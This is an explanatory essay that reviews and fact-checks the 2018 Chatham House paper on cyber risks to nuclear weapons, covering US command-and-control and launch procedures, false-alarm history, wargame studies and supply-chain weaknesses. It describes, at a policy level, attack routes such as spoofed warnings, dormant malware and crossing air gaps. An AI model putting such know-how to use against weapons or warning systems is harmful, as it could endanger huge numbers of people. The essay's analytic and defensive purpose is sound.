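# The 2018 Chatham House report on the cybersecurity of nuclear weapons systems

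## What is the report, and what systems does it describe?

*Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, by Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis, is a 24-page research paper on how hackers could interfere with nuclear weapons and with the computers and communication links that control them. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published it in January 2018. Unal and Lewis argue that old nuclear dangers have grown worse as digital parts have spread through nuclear forces, because each new part may give an attacker another way in. These dangers include a launch by mistake, a weapon that fails when a leader orders its use, and a breakdown in the chain of command. They do not claim that digital technology is the chief nuclear danger.

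In their view, hacking matters here because of what it could do to nuclear weapons, so better computer security is only part of the remedy. The rest is nuclear policy, such as how long leaders have to decide. In their words, "cyber risk reduction is actually about nuclear risk reduction". They add that specialists in nuclear policy had so far given the subject "scant attention".

In 2018 Unal was a research fellow in Chatham House's International Security Department, specializing in nuclear weapons policy, and had earlier worked as an analyst at NATO. Lewis was the department's research director and a former director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The paper grew out of a chapter they had written for UNIDIR's *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (2017). Chatham House then held a meeting of nuclear, cyber and artificial intelligence specialists in July 2017. Heather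 Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, and Austin Long, who had written on the planning of offensive cyber operations, prepared papers for it, and Unal and Lewis drew on the findings. They worked in partnership with the Stanley Foundation, a US foundation concerned with peace and security. The resulting policy paper is based on published material and expert discussion, and Unal and Lewis tested no equipment for it.

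### From a missile launch to a launch order

Much of the paper concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, links, people and procedures that warn of attack, support a leader's decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives an estimate of about 250 separate parts in the US system, on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) recounts how the armed services added to the system piece by piece from the 1950s onwards, without an overall design. It also describes the conflicting demands that a president's order always get through and that a weapon never go off by accident or without that order.

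Following a single warning shows how the parts fit together. If another country fired long-range missiles at the United States, early warning, the detection of missile launches by satellites and radars, would begin almost at once. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of US launch authority, sets out the steps. Infrared sensors on US satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and send the data to ground stations. The stations forward it to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

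Strategic Command divides this work into three tasks in a 2011 instruction, which Hayes (2026) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. (The Nautilus Institute, which Hayes directs, obtained the document under freedom of information law; some of its procedures may have changed since.) Detection means picking a launch out of background noise such as the aurora or the glare of the sun. Discrimination means working out whether the missile threatens anything the United States wants to protect. Notification means telling the command centres. Strategic Command accepted that it could adjust the rate of false reports but never bring it to zero, and it set different rates for two purposes that the same satellites serve. When short-range missiles threaten troops abroad, commanders want the fastest possible warning and tolerate more false ones. For an attack on North America,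 the instruction leaves "little room for error".

About ten minutes after launch, depending on where they started, the missiles come within range of large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. The military can then apply dual phenomenology, the rule that two independent sources using different physical principles must confirm an attack warning. The principles must differ because glare that fools an infrared sensor should not affect a radar.

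In the United States, a president can authorise a nuclear response without this confirmation, although Unal and Lewis present it as a requirement. Knight-Boyle points out that a president short of time could decide to launch on the satellite warning alone, before the ground radars have provided any data. Dual phenomenology does affect how much confidence officers place in a warning.

While the data come in, warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command judge how likely it is that the attack is real, and officials begin a conference. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that advisers first check the warning against other intelligence, more senior people then join, and the president comes in last, if at all. In a sudden mass attack, though, the president would probably join immediately. If the talk turns to nuclear strike options, the officer in charge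 at the Pentagon command centre convenes a second, formal meeting, called the nuclear decision conference, to record the president's order and check that it is genuine.

Only the US president can order a nuclear launch. The secretary of defense and the generals advise, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing on launch authority. Officers do, however, have a duty to refuse an illegal command. A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase that holds prepared strike options and communications equipment. The president confirms their identity by reading codes from a card called the "biscuit". Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the US coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that detection, discussion and transmission would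 leave the president less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

The Pentagon command centre then turns the decision into an emergency action message, an encrypted order reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the weapons. Staff could send it within a minute to bombers, missile silos and submarines, using land lines, radio and satellites. If an attack destroys the command centres on the ground, crews aboard specially equipped aircraft can take over, and some of those crews can launch the silo-based missiles themselves.

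Five two-officer crews are responsible for each squadron of 50 silo-based missiles. When a launch order arrives, each crew compares the codes in the order with those on a sealed card from a locked safe, enters the strike plan's number and turns its keys at the set time. Two crews are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other six officers refuse. The missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives. A submarine launch takes about 15 minutes and requires four people on board to take part. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile in flight.

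The unlocking codes in the message work with permissive action links. A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Without the right code, the circuits that ready the warhead for detonation will not operate. Unal and Lewis use the term more broadly, to cover locking, unlocking and recoding weapons and keeping launch orders secret and authentic. These controls are meant to stop a thief or an officer acting alone, but they would not stop a launch ordered by a president who believes a false warning, because a valid order includes the codes. Unal and Lewis worry most about this case, which they call an inadvertent launch, meaning one that results from unwitting reliance on false information.

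The report makes at least one clear mistake about hardware. It describes extremely low frequency radio, whose very long waves reach submarines deep under water, as a system that the United States uses. The US Navy's *Navy Announces Plan to Shut Down ELF Communications System* (2004) gave 30 September 2004 as the closing date, more than 13 years before the report came out. The report cites Pike's *Extremely Low Frequency Communications Program*, a web page last updated in February 2004, which explains the mistake. The Navy moved to 12 very low frequency transmitters around the world, according to HeraldNet's *Navy to scuttle controversial radio antennas*. The mistake does not affect the report's argument, but it shows how much outsiders rely on whatever information about these systems is online.

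The system has also changed since 2018, as the Defense Department is replacing many of its main elements, including the infrared satellites, the communications satellites and the airborne command posts. The *Defense Primer* from the Congressional Research Service cites an official estimate of $154 billion for upkeep and modernisation between 2025 and 2034. This modernisation partly tests the paper's thesis, since Unal and Lewis predicted that digitisation would create more openings for attack. Knight-Boyle also expects the risk to rise as modern networks replace older equipment, which she says was largely safe from cyberattack because it had no connection to the internet. Cortino and Murphy also see a strain in the shift to "internet-like networks", which may not have been proven under wartime conditions. Unal and Lewis differ from Knight-Boyle mainly on how safe the older equipment was.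 They put little trust in the air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from the internet and other outside networks, and they cite cases in which attackers or researchers got across one.

### The 13 vulnerable areas

Unal and Lewis reuse a list from their UNIDIR chapter of 13 areas within nuclear weapons systems that could be open to cyberattack. Four of them are communications links, where an attacker would target orders and reports in transit. These links run between command centres, between the command centres of allies, from command stations to missiles and their launch platforms, and from missiles in flight to the ground or to space.

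The largest group, with six entries, is information that people or weapons need to aim and make decisions. It covers the intelligence centres that interpret events, the targeting data that crews load before launch, live targeting data from satellites and from ground stations, weather readings, and the position of the launching platform. A submarine's missiles can't find their targets, for example, unless the submarine's own position is known. If an attacker altered such data, every machine might still appear to work, and the change could stay hidden until launch.

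Two more entries cover the digital technology used in transport and in the laboratories and assembly plants where people build and maintain the weapons. These have little to do with launch decisions, but they relate to the paper's concern with suppliers. The final entry is robotic and autonomous systems within the strategic infrastructure. Unal and Lewis fear that operators will come to accept a machine's output without question.

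The list identifies areas that are potentially vulnerable, but Unal and Lewis do not report a break-in, or even a known flaw, for every one. The entries also vary greatly in scope. The entry "communications between command and control centres" covers a large part of NC3, while weather data is a single input. Early-warning satellites and radars have no entry of their own, even though the paper's most serious scenario depends on them. Unal and Lewis cover them separately, when they discuss command and control.

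### How the paper assesses risk

Nearly all the evidence comes from open sources: press reports, official documents, academic articles and the work of other institutes. Unal and Lewis did not interview officials or officers, and they suggest such interviews as future research. They acknowledge in a footnote that their account of command and control rests mainly on US information, since that is what is available, and they call for a study of all the nuclear-armed states. This limits the account, because each of the nine states has its own arrangements. The main non-US example in that part of the paper is Perimeter, a Soviet backup command system. Many believed it would answer a nuclear strike automatically, but a retired colonel of the Russian missile forces maintained that a human crew still had to carry out the launch. Unal and Lewis leave open how much automation Russia has today.

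A conventional risk assessment multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would do. Unal and Lewis think the probability of a successful cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system is too hard to quantify, so they propose a three-part qualitative assessment instead. An analyst would ask who might attack and with what skill (the threat), where the system is weak (the vulnerability), and what would follow if the attack worked (the consequence). The worst consequence they list is a missile launch or warhead detonation that no leader intended. The less severe ones are a loss of confidence in the weapons, doubts among allies who rely on US protection, and a greater chance of crisis.

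Unal and Lewis also decline to rank the routes of attack, because a success by any one of them could compromise an entire system. That is a fair reason not to ignore any route, but it doesn't help a defence ministry decide what to fix first. A forged weather reading and a forged launch order differ in how easy they are to produce and how likely officers are to catch them. Unal and Lewis recognise this gap and recommend a later study to grade the threat for each route.

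The report's introduction describes the likelihood of attempted attacks as "relatively high and increasing", but the report gives no probabilities. The phrase refers only to attempts, which may well be common even if successes are rare. The report names other states as the biggest threat and also lists hackers, organised criminals and terrorists. Two months later, Unal (2018) wrote in *Cyber Armageddon*, a short magazine article, that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would take "extraordinary state-level capabilities" and physical or virtual access to closed networks. If so, few of the non-state groups in the report could carry out such an attack without a government's help.

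## How could false or missing data lead to a nuclear launch?

Unal and Lewis name three ways an attacker could interfere with a decision about launching nuclear weapons. Data manipulation means altering genuine information that missile systems or their operators receive. Cyber jamming means blocking a system or channel, as in a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a computer until it stops responding. Cyber spoofing means creating false information that appears to come from a legitimate source. They worry most about spoofing, which they think "could hijack decision-making".

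Suppose a country's satellites detect a single missile that a neighbour has fired as a test. An attacker could manipulate the report to show 20 missiles or a course towards the capital, or jam the channel so that the report never arrives. An attacker could also spoof a convincing report of a missile when none has been fired. Manipulation and spoofing both give leaders a false picture that they may have no reason to doubt. After jamming, officers can usually tell that data is missing but not why, because a broken cable, a hacker or the start of a real attack could each cut it off.

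It isn't obvious how leaders would react to that silence. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) quote the political scientist Stephen Cimbala, who fears that a state facing sudden gaps in its warning systems might strike first. They find it just as plausible that such a state would realise it was weaker than it had thought, and compromise. Much may depend on how much time leaders have. In *Can nuclear weapons be hacked?* (Dunn, 2018), Andrew Futter, who studies nuclear weapons at the University of Leicester, says that India and Pakistan would have very little, and that even a denial-of-service attack during a crisis could cause rapid escalation there.

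An attacker might also forge a launch order. Unal and Lewis say, without citing a source, that a US submarine must surface and validate any order it receives at an unexpected time. Gartzke and Lindsay describe CANOPY WING, an alleged US programme from the Cold War that reportedly included computer-simulated voices to give false commands to Soviet aircraft and submarines. It is known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. A forged US order would need the right codes, which an order from a misled president would already have. Unal told Dunn that a leader's faulty decision, based on misinformation, was "the most worrisome part".

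### A false warning in a crisis

In a crisis, leaders may already expect an attack and have only minutes to judge whether one has begun. The main technical protection against a false warning is dual phenomenology, the cross-check between satellites and radars. Unal and Lewis call this method "not infallible". If attackers interfered with the communications it relies on, leaders might give an order without enough information, or at least lose confidence in the method. Unal and Lewis don't say how much protection the method gives.

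Suppose, using error rates invented for illustration, that a satellite and a radar each report an attack falsely 1 time in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together 1 time in 1,000,000 (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, such as a fault in software that handles data from both. The shared cause makes both wrong together 1 time in 100,000. Their other errors still coincide by chance about 1 time in 1,000,000, which brings the total to roughly 1 in 90,000. If the shared cause accounts for 10% of errors, the total is about 1 in 10,000.

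So a small shared weakness removes much of the benefit of having two sensors. This arithmetic covers only random errors, though, and an attacker could deliberately look for whatever the two sensors share and wait for a tense moment to exploit it. The risk then depends on how hard the shared part is to reach, which error rates don't measure.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, reaches a similar view in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) by studying how warning networks fit together. She thinks false data from one or a few sensors is unlikely to change the overall picture, because analysts can compare many sources and discard any that don't match. She is more worried about the centres that combine the data.

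In June 1980, a fault in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages to other command posts produced two false alarms in the United States. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated them for the Senate Armed Services Committee and described the cause in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). NORAD analysed sensor data and sent the results to three other command posts. To show that the lines were working, it also sent them a constant filler message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip in the equipment failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

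At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The command's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union. A little later the Pentagon's display showed an attack from submarines.

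Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the data were false, and Hart and Goldwater give three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, which officers could see because the satellites and some of the radars also sent data directly to each post. The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed from post to post.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly even though the machines had failed. That seems fair with regard to a launch, since the president never joined a conference and no one proposed firing anything. But human judgment did not prevent every military reaction. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD deliberately ran its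 system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again.

The National Security Archive, in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, says the chip cost 46 cents and "supposedly" caused the alarms, but an engineering analysis listed by Hart and Goldwater identified it as the cause. NORAD had been unable to see what it was sending to the other posts, so afterward it added a display that showed this. It also changed the format of the filler message. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

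The episode is only a partial guide to spoofing. Two of the three clues arose because the fault produced implausible numbers, and an attacker would presumably try to make the numbers plausible. A closer parallel is the alarm of 9 November 1979, when simulated data entered NORAD's live system by mistake and showed a mass attack. Officers recognised that alarm as false too. Gartzke and Lindsay infer from such mistakes that someone could, at least technically, cause one on purpose. They add that an attacker would face formidable problems of intelligence, planning and control, and that NORAD discovered its mistakes and recovered.

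False indications were also routine. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. Four alarms in that period led to the next, more senior level of conference, and none led to the final level, which includes the president. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether officers confused by stray data could have handled a real attack that followed it. Unal and Lewis raise much the same concern when they warn that decision-makers cannot rely on a compromised system.

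### Doubts about a country's own weapons

In Unal and Lewis's second route to harm, an attacker could plant malware during peacetime that stays inactive until a certain condition arises, such as the arrival of a launch order. The owner of the weapons might not find it for days or years, or ever. Governments know this is possible, so they can't be sure their weapons would work, even if nobody has tampered with them. Unal and Lewis expect this doubt to affect military decisions and nuclear doctrine, but don't explain how it would lead to a launch. The usual argument is that a state afraid of losing its weapons may fire them early, or loosen its control over them so that they can still be fired after an attack.

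Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people might behave in this position. They divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. They told some teams that the neighbour had a cyber weapon that would probably stop them from launching. For other teams, only their own state had such a weapon, both states had one, or neither did. Each team planned its response to a first crisis and then to a worse one, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

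The weakness mostly made players cautious. No team that had only the weakness used nuclear weapons, and no team's plan gave fear of hacking as a reason for using them. In the first crisis, 60% of the players in these teams thought the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and in the second 48% did. Some explained that they doubted their weapons would work. However, one team with both the weapon and the weakness gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch in retaliation for either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command system. Giving them this authority makes a mistaken launch more likely.

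These results are evidence against the idea that doubt leads quickly to a first strike, but the players knew about their weakness, whereas hidden malware is dangerous partly because nobody knows about it. The cyber weapon in the game also blocked launches rather than creating false warnings, so the game didn't test whether a spoofed attack would fool anyone.

### Overconfidence after a secret attack

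In the third route Unal and Lewis describe, one state secretly disables another's nuclear forces. The attack prevents a launch at first, but they suggest that in a crisis both sides could then be too confident in their ability to retaliate and take greater risks.

The report gives no source for this passage. It cites the published version of Gartzke and Lindsay's article, from the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2017, but only for the reported sabotage of North Korean missile tests. Gartzke and Lindsay work the argument out in much more detail. Nuclear weapons deter best when an opponent knows about them, and a state can reveal a good deal about its arsenal without making it less destructive. But once a state reveals a cyber weapon, the target can repair the weakness it exploits. A state that has disabled an enemy's command system therefore can't threaten the enemy with this without losing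 the advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

In a crisis, neither side sees a need to back down, and each expects the other to give way. The attacker believes that the target can't retaliate, and the target doesn't know that anything has changed. Only the target is necessarily overconfident, although Unal and Lewis describe both sides that way. The attacker is overconfident only if the attack has worked less well than it believes, for instance because some missiles can still fly.

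Gartzke and Lindsay also set out how the result would depend on what the target notices:

| What the target believes | No one has compromised its system | An attacker has compromised its system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| There is a compromise that it can't repair | The opponent can bluff, or the target may fire before it loses its weapons | The attacker can coerce it, or the target may fire before it loses its weapons |
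| It has found and repaired a compromise | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

They consider a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, the most dangerous pairing. The stronger state is more able to carry out the attack, which the weaker one is less able to detect. A secret attack also looks most attractive in this pairing, since it might protect the stronger state from retaliation if war came anyway.

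The game by Schneider and colleagues supports the attacker's half of this argument. In the second crisis, 82% of the teams that had only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92% of those that had both the weapon and the weakness. Only teams with the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons (21% of those that had it alone and 11% of those that also had the weakness). With 115 teams in four groups, 21% is perhaps half a dozen teams, so the exact figures don't mean much. More strikingly, over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the weapon more powerful than a real one was likely to be. The teams also had no live opponent, so the game couldn't show what happens when two confident governments confront each other.

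### Are attacks likely to succeed?

Even if attackers try often, a spoofed warning would cause a launch only if several steps all succeeded. The attacker would have to get into the system and produce convincing data. The data would have to hold up when checked against other sources, officers would have to believe it, and a leader would have to decide to fire.

In March 2018, Unal thought that an attack would require a state's capabilities. She expected the attacker to exploit a range of weaknesses, such as flaws in suppliers' products, poor design or altered software. Someone working inside a weapons complex could also plant malware. At the time, Unal took it as fact that no state had yet carried out such an attack, and thought the reasons worth examining. By May she was less sure, and told Dunn that "we don't know if they have or not". Her later view is easier to defend, since a successful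 secret attack would leave no public record.

Other specialists also stress the difficulty. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate such systems, but that it would be extremely hard to get in remotely and take control without anyone noticing. Futter (2016), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, points to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It took years and great expertise to perfect, and the damage was still limited. He thinks hacking complicates the old problems of nuclear command but does not transform them. Gartzke and Lindsay think such operations add slightly to a risk that is still minuscule, but that even a slight increase deserves attention because a nuclear war would be so destructive.

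### Artificial intelligence and human judgment

Unal and Lewis give AI only a few paragraphs. They accept that it could improve cybersecurity but warn that it could also encourage automation bias, or unquestioning trust in machines. (They cite a blog post and a 2010 review in the journal *Human Factors*.) They think governments may one day hand some decisions to systems that learn from experience instead of following fixed instructions. They want people to keep responsibility because human judgment has helped prevent disaster in past near misses.

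The passage is less convincing on AI as a tool of deception. Unal and Lewis cite a speech in which Vladimir Putin predicted that the leader in AI would rule the world. They link it to a Russian device that can imitate aircraft or a missile attack, but offer no evidence that the device uses AI.

Unal's example of good judgment is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer in charge of an early-warning station one night in September 1983. The satellite system reported that five US missiles were on their way, and Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He had spent a decade at the base helping to develop its systems, so he knew what a fault looked like, and he had a sense of how the United States would probably attack. Unal told Dunn that a spoofing attack could look the same as that false alarm to the person on duty.

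That kind of knowledge may be harder to acquire now. Schneider, writing in 2026, says machine learning can combine data from many sensors and keep a warning system working when some of them fail. But she says the algorithms are particularly vulnerable to manipulated data and become harder for operators to understand as they grow more complex. She expects that even small manipulations could lead operators to distrust all of the system's output. A commander could face this problem or its reverse, automation bias. She also suggests that an attacker could insert deepfakes, realistic material made with AI, into military radio links, though she thinks this would be physically difficult and gives no example of it happening.

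Schneider reasons from the design of networks and has not tested her claims on a warning system. She complains that too much writing on hacking and nuclear stability relies on unfounded assumptions, and she lists Unal and Lewis among those who have warned of the danger. But she shares their fears. She considers attacks that corrupt data and people's trust in it the most dangerous, and she worries more about a launch in panic or on bad information than about a deliberate first strike.

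The 2023 game suggests another way machines could gain control over launches. Some teams that learned of a weakness in their command system chose to automate retaliation so that an enemy could not prevent it by cutting their communications. One planned to take its command system to "an autonomous level". Unal and Lewis treat automation as a source of cyber risk, but these teams chose it because they feared a cyberattack.

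## How could weapons be compromised through their suppliers, and how sound are the examples?

An attacker may not have to break into a nuclear weapons system if they can compromise its supply chain by tampering with hardware or software before installation or during maintenance. Private companies do much of the work of developing and managing the US and British arsenals, and Unal and Lewis call this "a relatively ungoverned space". They acknowledge in a footnote that the United States considers suppliers in its risk planning, but they can't tell how well.

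Most countries buy computer chips on the world market instead of making their own. Software companies often keep a backdoor, a private way into a product they have sold, to fix bugs. A hacker who discovers the backdoor can use it too. Military contracts name the exact parts and programs that a supplier must deliver, and some of these may be obsolete or compromised by the time they reach a weapon. Even the digital equipment that engineers use to test a submarine's backup generator could carry malware.

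Hackers also attack the companies themselves. Unal and Lewis list breaches at General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman in 2010, an attack on Lockheed Martin in 2011, and the case of a Chinese businessman whom a US court sent to prison in 2016 for helping hackers steal military information from Boeing. Companies may keep quiet about such attacks to protect their share price and reputation or to avoid lawsuits, so a government may not learn what a hacker took. These examples all involve intrusion or theft. Unal and Lewis give no example of anyone altering a part on its way into a nuclear weapon, although stolen designs could help someone plan to do so.

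### What a compromised chip could do

Unal and Lewis write that a compromised chip could leak data while seeming to work normally, corrupt the data it handles, or stop working. They take this list from a 2013 Brookings Institution study by John Villasenor.

The harm a compromised chip could do depends on where it is. It can leak data only if it has a way to send it out, which a contractor's office computer has and a sealed warhead probably doesn't. A chip that corrupts data in a guidance computer could send a missile off course, and one that fails could stop the weapon from working. Neither would produce a valid launch order, so tampering with a weapon's own parts mainly threatens its reliability. A compromised chip in a warning network could help create a false alarm.

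To remedy this, Unal and Lewis propose making systems secure by design, which means building security in from the design stage instead of adding it later. They apply this to manufacturing and maintenance as well as the original plans. Later repairs are slow. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that officials on one US weapons programme were supposed to install software patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Testing is needed because a faulty patch in a missile could be catastrophic, but the weapon operates with a known flaw until the patch is installed.

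### Air gaps and submarines

Unal and Lewis think militaries should stop relying on keeping their most important computers disconnected from the internet, a defence they often cite in response to such worries. The report's main evidence against these air gaps is Stuxnet, which reached Iran's isolated centrifuge controls on a thumb drive. Stuxnet is also an example of an attack through suppliers, although the report doesn't use it as one. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, reported in 2014 that the first five organisations Stuxnet infected were Iranian firms that worked on industrial control systems or supplied parts for them.

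Unal and Lewis also cite two laboratory experiments. In 2014 researchers used radio signals to link an isolated computer to a mobile phone, and in 2016 a team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel extracted data from an isolated computer through the noise of its cooling fans. These are weaker evidence than Stuxnet because both methods required malware already on the computer, so they show how a spy could get information out but not how to break in.

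Submarines are the hardest case for the argument. People who consider them safe say that a submerged submarine is cut off from outside networks. Unal and Lewis reply that submarines don't stay submerged, and that someone could introduce malware during maintenance in dock. That is true, but isolation at sea still limits an attacker. Malware planted in port would have to work without further instructions and activate at the right moment. The attacker might never learn whether it had worked, and couldn't easily correct a mistake.

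In weapons tests studied by GAO, one system satisfactorily kept out remote attackers but failed to stop insiders or people who could get physically close to it. GAO also found that some officials thought their systems were secure because they had no direct internet connection, and warned that attackers could still get in through radio and radar receivers. A submarine at sea, for example, has to receive radio messages. An air gap therefore seems worth having as one layer of defence, but not as the only one.

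### Checking the missile examples

For North Korea, Unal and Lewis combine recovered rocket parts, which are the firmer evidence, with press reports of US sabotage. Debris from an Unha-3 rocket launched in 2012 included components from the United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea, and UN sanctions did not restrict most of these components. A UN panel also identified foreign-made parts, such as pressure transmitters, from that launch and another in February 2016. A foreign intelligence agency could in principle have tampered with parts like these, but Unal and Lewis don't report that anyone found an altered part, and both rockets put a satellite into orbit.

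The claim that the United States sabotaged North Korea's missile tests is a separate one. David Sanger and William Broad of the *New York Times* reported in March 2017 that President Obama had stepped up cyber and electronic attacks on the tests three years earlier, and that many tests then failed. They also reported that some experts doubted this explanation and thought manufacturing errors, disgruntled insiders or incompetence could explain the failures. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile analyst at the Middlebury Institute, argued in *Foreign Policy* the next month that the failures were mostly in new types of missile, which often fail in any country. Unal and Patricia Lewis leave these doubts out. They write that the United States "is reported to have" caused test failures, which accurately describes the press coverage, but they then treat North Korea's vulnerability as a reason to worry about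 every other nuclear-armed state.

The Minuteman example changed more in the retelling. Unal and Lewis write that the silos housing US Minuteman missiles "are believed to be particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks". Their source is a March 2017 *New York Times* article by Bruce Blair, also available from Gulf News as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*. Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to Jacobson's *Q&A* (2018), and later helped found Global Zero, a group opposed to nuclear weapons.

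In Blair's account, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 missiles for nearly an hour in 2010. The Air Force traced the problem to a badly installed circuit card. Obama told investigators to keep looking for similar weaknesses, and officials involved told Blair they found that hackers could have used the silos' internet connections to shut down the missiles' guidance systems. Repairs would have taken days or weeks.

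Blair described this weakness in the past tense, as one the government had found and fixed. It would have prevented the missiles from launching, and he did not say that it could have launched them. Unal and Lewis describe it in the present tense and attribute the finding to "a report issued by the Obama administration", whereas Blair cites only unnamed officials. They add that Boeing had a contract to address the risk, but the title of the February 2016 article they cite describes Boeing continuing to upgrade and maintain the guidance systems, which sounds like routine work.

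Unal and Lewis could have used a better example from the same article by Blair. He wrote that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon discovered that outside hackers could have taken control of a radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would check any unexpected order through a second source before accepting it. This may be where Unal and Lewis got their unsourced statement that a submarine must surface to validate such an order, though Blair doesn't mention surfacing.

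Unal and Lewis's weakest example is their statement that German-owned Patriot missiles in Turkey "were reported to have been hacked in 2015". Patriots are air-defence missiles and carry no nuclear warheads. The claim came from a German newspaper, *Behörden Spiegel*, which reported that the system had carried out "mysterious" commands in late 2014 or early 2015. The German Defence Ministry told Abbany (2015), in *Has Germany's Patriot missile system been hacked?*, that it had looked into the matter intensively and found no evidence. The newspaper's editor stood by an unnamed source in the armed forces, but said the Patriot claim took up only four or five lines of a longer investigation. He called his suggestion that someone had tampered with the chips a hypothesis.

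Sandro Gaycken, a security expert who had advised the German government, told Abbany he had heard that the incident never happened. He still thought such an attack was possible, because military systems use commercial computer technology and share its flaws. Unal and Lewis mention neither the denial nor Gaycken's doubts. Van Benthem and Lahmann include the denial in *Alleged hacking of Patriot missiles (2014-2015)* and call the hacking only alleged.

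Unal and Lewis are fairer about Windows XP, an operating system that Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014. They repeat a press report that HMS *Queen Elizabeth*, a new British aircraft carrier, ran a customised version in its control room, and that critics had the same worry about the Trident submarines. They also include the Defence Ministry's reply that the systems were up to date and the new carriers would not use XP once in operation. They add in a footnote that WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that seemed to prove the critics right, mostly infected computers running the newer Windows 7. The carrier has no nuclear weapons, so only the submarines are relevant to the argument, and old software there is dangerous mainly if someone can get malicious code aboard.

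### Smaller errors

Unal and Lewis write that WikiLeaks revealed Presidential Policy Directive 20, a secret US order on cyber operations, but Edward Snowden leaked it and the *Guardian* published it in June 2013. The error doesn't affect their argument, because the directive is genuine and they use it only to show that the United States prepares for offensive cyber operations.

The Chatham House report also describes Russia's "Kanyon" as an autonomous submarine that can launch ballistic missiles. Kanyon is the Pentagon's name for Poseidon, a very large nuclear-powered torpedo that would carry its warhead to the target and cannot launch missiles. The report's two sources for the description are a blog called *Fanatical Futurist* and a Sputnik article about a drone control system for destroyers. The example still fits the report's point about automation, because Kanyon is an unmanned nuclear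 weapon.

The Chatham House report also makes an arithmetical error. It says that nine nuclear-armed countries produce at least 18 scenarios with one aggressor and one defender, but each of the nine could attack any of the other eight, which makes 72. The figure of 18 may come from adding nine aggressors to nine defenders. A government that followed the report's proposal to study every scenario would therefore have four times as many to study.

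These three mistakes do little to weaken the report's argument. The errors in the Minuteman and Patriot examples matter more. Once those are corrected, Unal and Lewis can still point to break-ins at defence contractors, but not to any confirmed case of a hacker reaching a nuclear weapon or altering a part meant for one.

### What US auditors found later

Better evidence appeared nine months after the paper, when the US Government Accountability Office published a review of the Defense Department's tests from 2012 to 2017 of major weapons still in development. In nearly every system they tested, the department's testers had found flaws serious enough to threaten the system's mission.

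A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Defense Department official objected that such times mean little, since a determined attacker could spend months or years trying. Several systems ran commercial or open-source software with its default password, which testers looked up online. In one system, the developers had fixed only 1 of 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and officials blamed a contractor's error.

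People were also slow to notice attacks. One team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks. When another team forced a system to reboot, the operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal. Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity test.

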